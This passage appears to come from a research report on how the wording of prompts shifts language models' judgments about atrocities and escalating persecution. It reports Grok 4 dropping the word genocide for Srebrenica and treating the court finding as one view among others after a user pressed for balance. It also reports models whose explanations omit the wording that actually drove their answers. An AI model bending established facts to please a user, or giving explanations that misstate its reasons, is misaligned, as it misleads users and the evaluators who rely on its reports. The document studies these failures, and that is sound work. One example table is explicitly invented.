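| Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking | 7% | 7% |

International courts have ruled that the 1995 Srebrenica massacre was genocide. In one conversation, a user asked Grok 4 to stop calling it genocide at the start of a summary. The model changed the title to "The Srebrenica Events" and presented the legal finding as one perspective among others.

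With 15 conversations in each cell, the increases for the first three models are far too large to be chance, but a 7% failure rate is only one conversation, and the true rate could be as high as about 30%. Anthropic's models wrote the scenarios, ran the conversations and scored them, which could have favoured Claude. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest overall failure rate, so the scoring didn't simply favour Anthropic's models.

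The Srebrenica conversation was about how to write a summary. If the user had asked whether genocide took place, Grok 4 might have given a probability close to 100%. The results therefore show that a request for balance can change what a model writes, but they don't show that it changes the model's assessment of the evidence.

The same pressure could also change an alarm from yes to no, since the model writes that answer too. A prompt that asks for a "balanced assessment" might produce fewer false alarms on controls but more misses on escalating scenarios. Asking for the most accurate probability is safer, because a request for balance contains no information about what will happen.

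A model may also underestimate the danger if it doesn't recognize a slur in a hostile broadcast. Grok 4 failed 60% of Kryshtal's scenarios with coded insults, while the best models failed none. In one, the user called the Rohingya of Myanmar "kalar", a slur, and Grok 4 didn't object. The evaluator can check for this problem by adding a short explanation of the slur to a second version of the account. If the probability rises, the model had probably missed the meaning.

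The evidence on professions is harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini failed 53% of the scenarios in which the user claimed a profession, compared with 13% of the basic ones. But in one example, a senior policy analyst asked for an "unvarnished assessment without political correctness", and that request could have caused the failures instead of the job title. The profession also belonged to the user, so the result may not apply to prompts that assign a role to the model.

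### Condemning words in descriptions of violence

A model's answer depends on the wording of the event report as well as the wording of the question. Muki and Owolabi added phrases to reports of clear-cut events in Nigeria and Cameroon and counted how often the models' classification of the event changed. As a control, they made neutral edits, such as changing "Monday" to "Tuesday".

| Phrase or edit | Category changed, Nigeria | Category changed, Cameroon |
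|---|---|---|
| "unprovoked" | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| "using excessive force" | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Neutral edits | 4.4% | 12.2% |

The two condemning phrases had a clear effect in Nigeria. In Cameroon, neutral edits changed almost as many answers as the phrases did, so the phrases may have had no effect there beyond the models' general instability. The study's highest rate of changed answers, 66.7% for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, comes from only six cases, and its 95% interval runs from 22% to 96%. Attributing a Nigerian event to state-run media changed 7.9% of answers, not clearly more than neutral edits did.

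Muki and Owolabi conclude that the models respond more to a report's framing of an event than to what happened, which is too strong for some of the phrases. The word "unprovoked" gives information about the event, since an unprovoked attack is less likely to be a battle between two armed groups. A sensible reader could take it into account, though it should rarely outweigh a clear description of who fought whom.

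Training on African conflict reports made models less sensitive to wording. For Nigeria, condemning phrases changed 34% of answers from OLMo 2 7B and 26% from Mistral 7B, but only 8% and 11% from the two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained this way. All six models tested were small, so larger ones may be more stable.

The models' explanations rarely mentioned the wording that had changed their answers. When an edit to a report from Cameroon changed Llama 3.2 3B's answer, the model nearly always gave a new explanation, but it cited the edited words as the reason in only 18% of cases. Mistral did so in 8%. An evaluator therefore can't rule out an effect of wording because a model's explanation doesn't mention it.

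In a test on persecution, accounts of cases that escalated will probably contain more words such as "brutally" and "unprovoked", because their writers knew the outcome. The evaluator should remove these words from all the accounts, whether or not the case escalated, or test each account with and without them.

### Separating wording from answer format

A fair comparison of yes-or-no alarms and probabilities keeps the wording the same. To measure the effect of wording too, an evaluator can write one version that calls the event "genocide" and another that only describes it, then use each version to ask for an alarm and for a probability. All four prompts define the same event and deadline. The evaluator uses all four with each account, in separate conversations.

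The table gives invented results for 40 escalating scenarios and 40 controls. The evaluator has fixed the threshold for the probabilities beforehand.

| Wording | Format | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | Yes or no | 90% | 35% | 1.67 |
| Description only | Probability | 75% | 15% | 1.71 |
| "Genocide" | Yes or no | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| "Genocide" | Probability | 75% | 15% | 1.71 |

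When both questions describe the killing without using the word "genocide", the false-alarm rate is 35% for the yes or no question and 15% for the probability question. Using the word makes the model answer yes less often, which lowers the yes or no rate to 20%, but it has no effect on the probabilities. An evaluator who compared a yes or no question about "genocide" with a probability question that describes the killing would therefore see a difference of only 5 points and might underestimate the effect of the format.

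The model's d′ is about the same in all four rows, so the word and the format changed only how readily it raises an alarm.

This design should also include neutral edits, such as changing the day on which the decree appeared. If that edit alters 12% of the yes or no answers and adding the word "genocide" alters 15%, there is little evidence that the word matters. With a neutral version of each of the four prompts, 80 accounts require 640 calls.

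The evaluator can add the other changes one at a time. The original wording and the six changes in the first table make seven wordings. Using each in both formats takes 14 prompts, or 1,120 calls for 80 accounts. Testing every combination of the six changes would take 10,240 calls. Testing them one at a time takes fewer calls but would miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. For example, giving the model a monitor's role might have an effect only when the prompt also states the stakes.

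None of the three studies tested these six changes on accounts of persecution that might escalate. Jhang's reasoning-first experiment comes closest, but it used photo captions. Hearsay, condemning words and requests for balance also need testing on such accounts, with both escalating scenarios and controls. The word "genocide" is a good one to test first, because it is part of the question analysts are most likely to ask.
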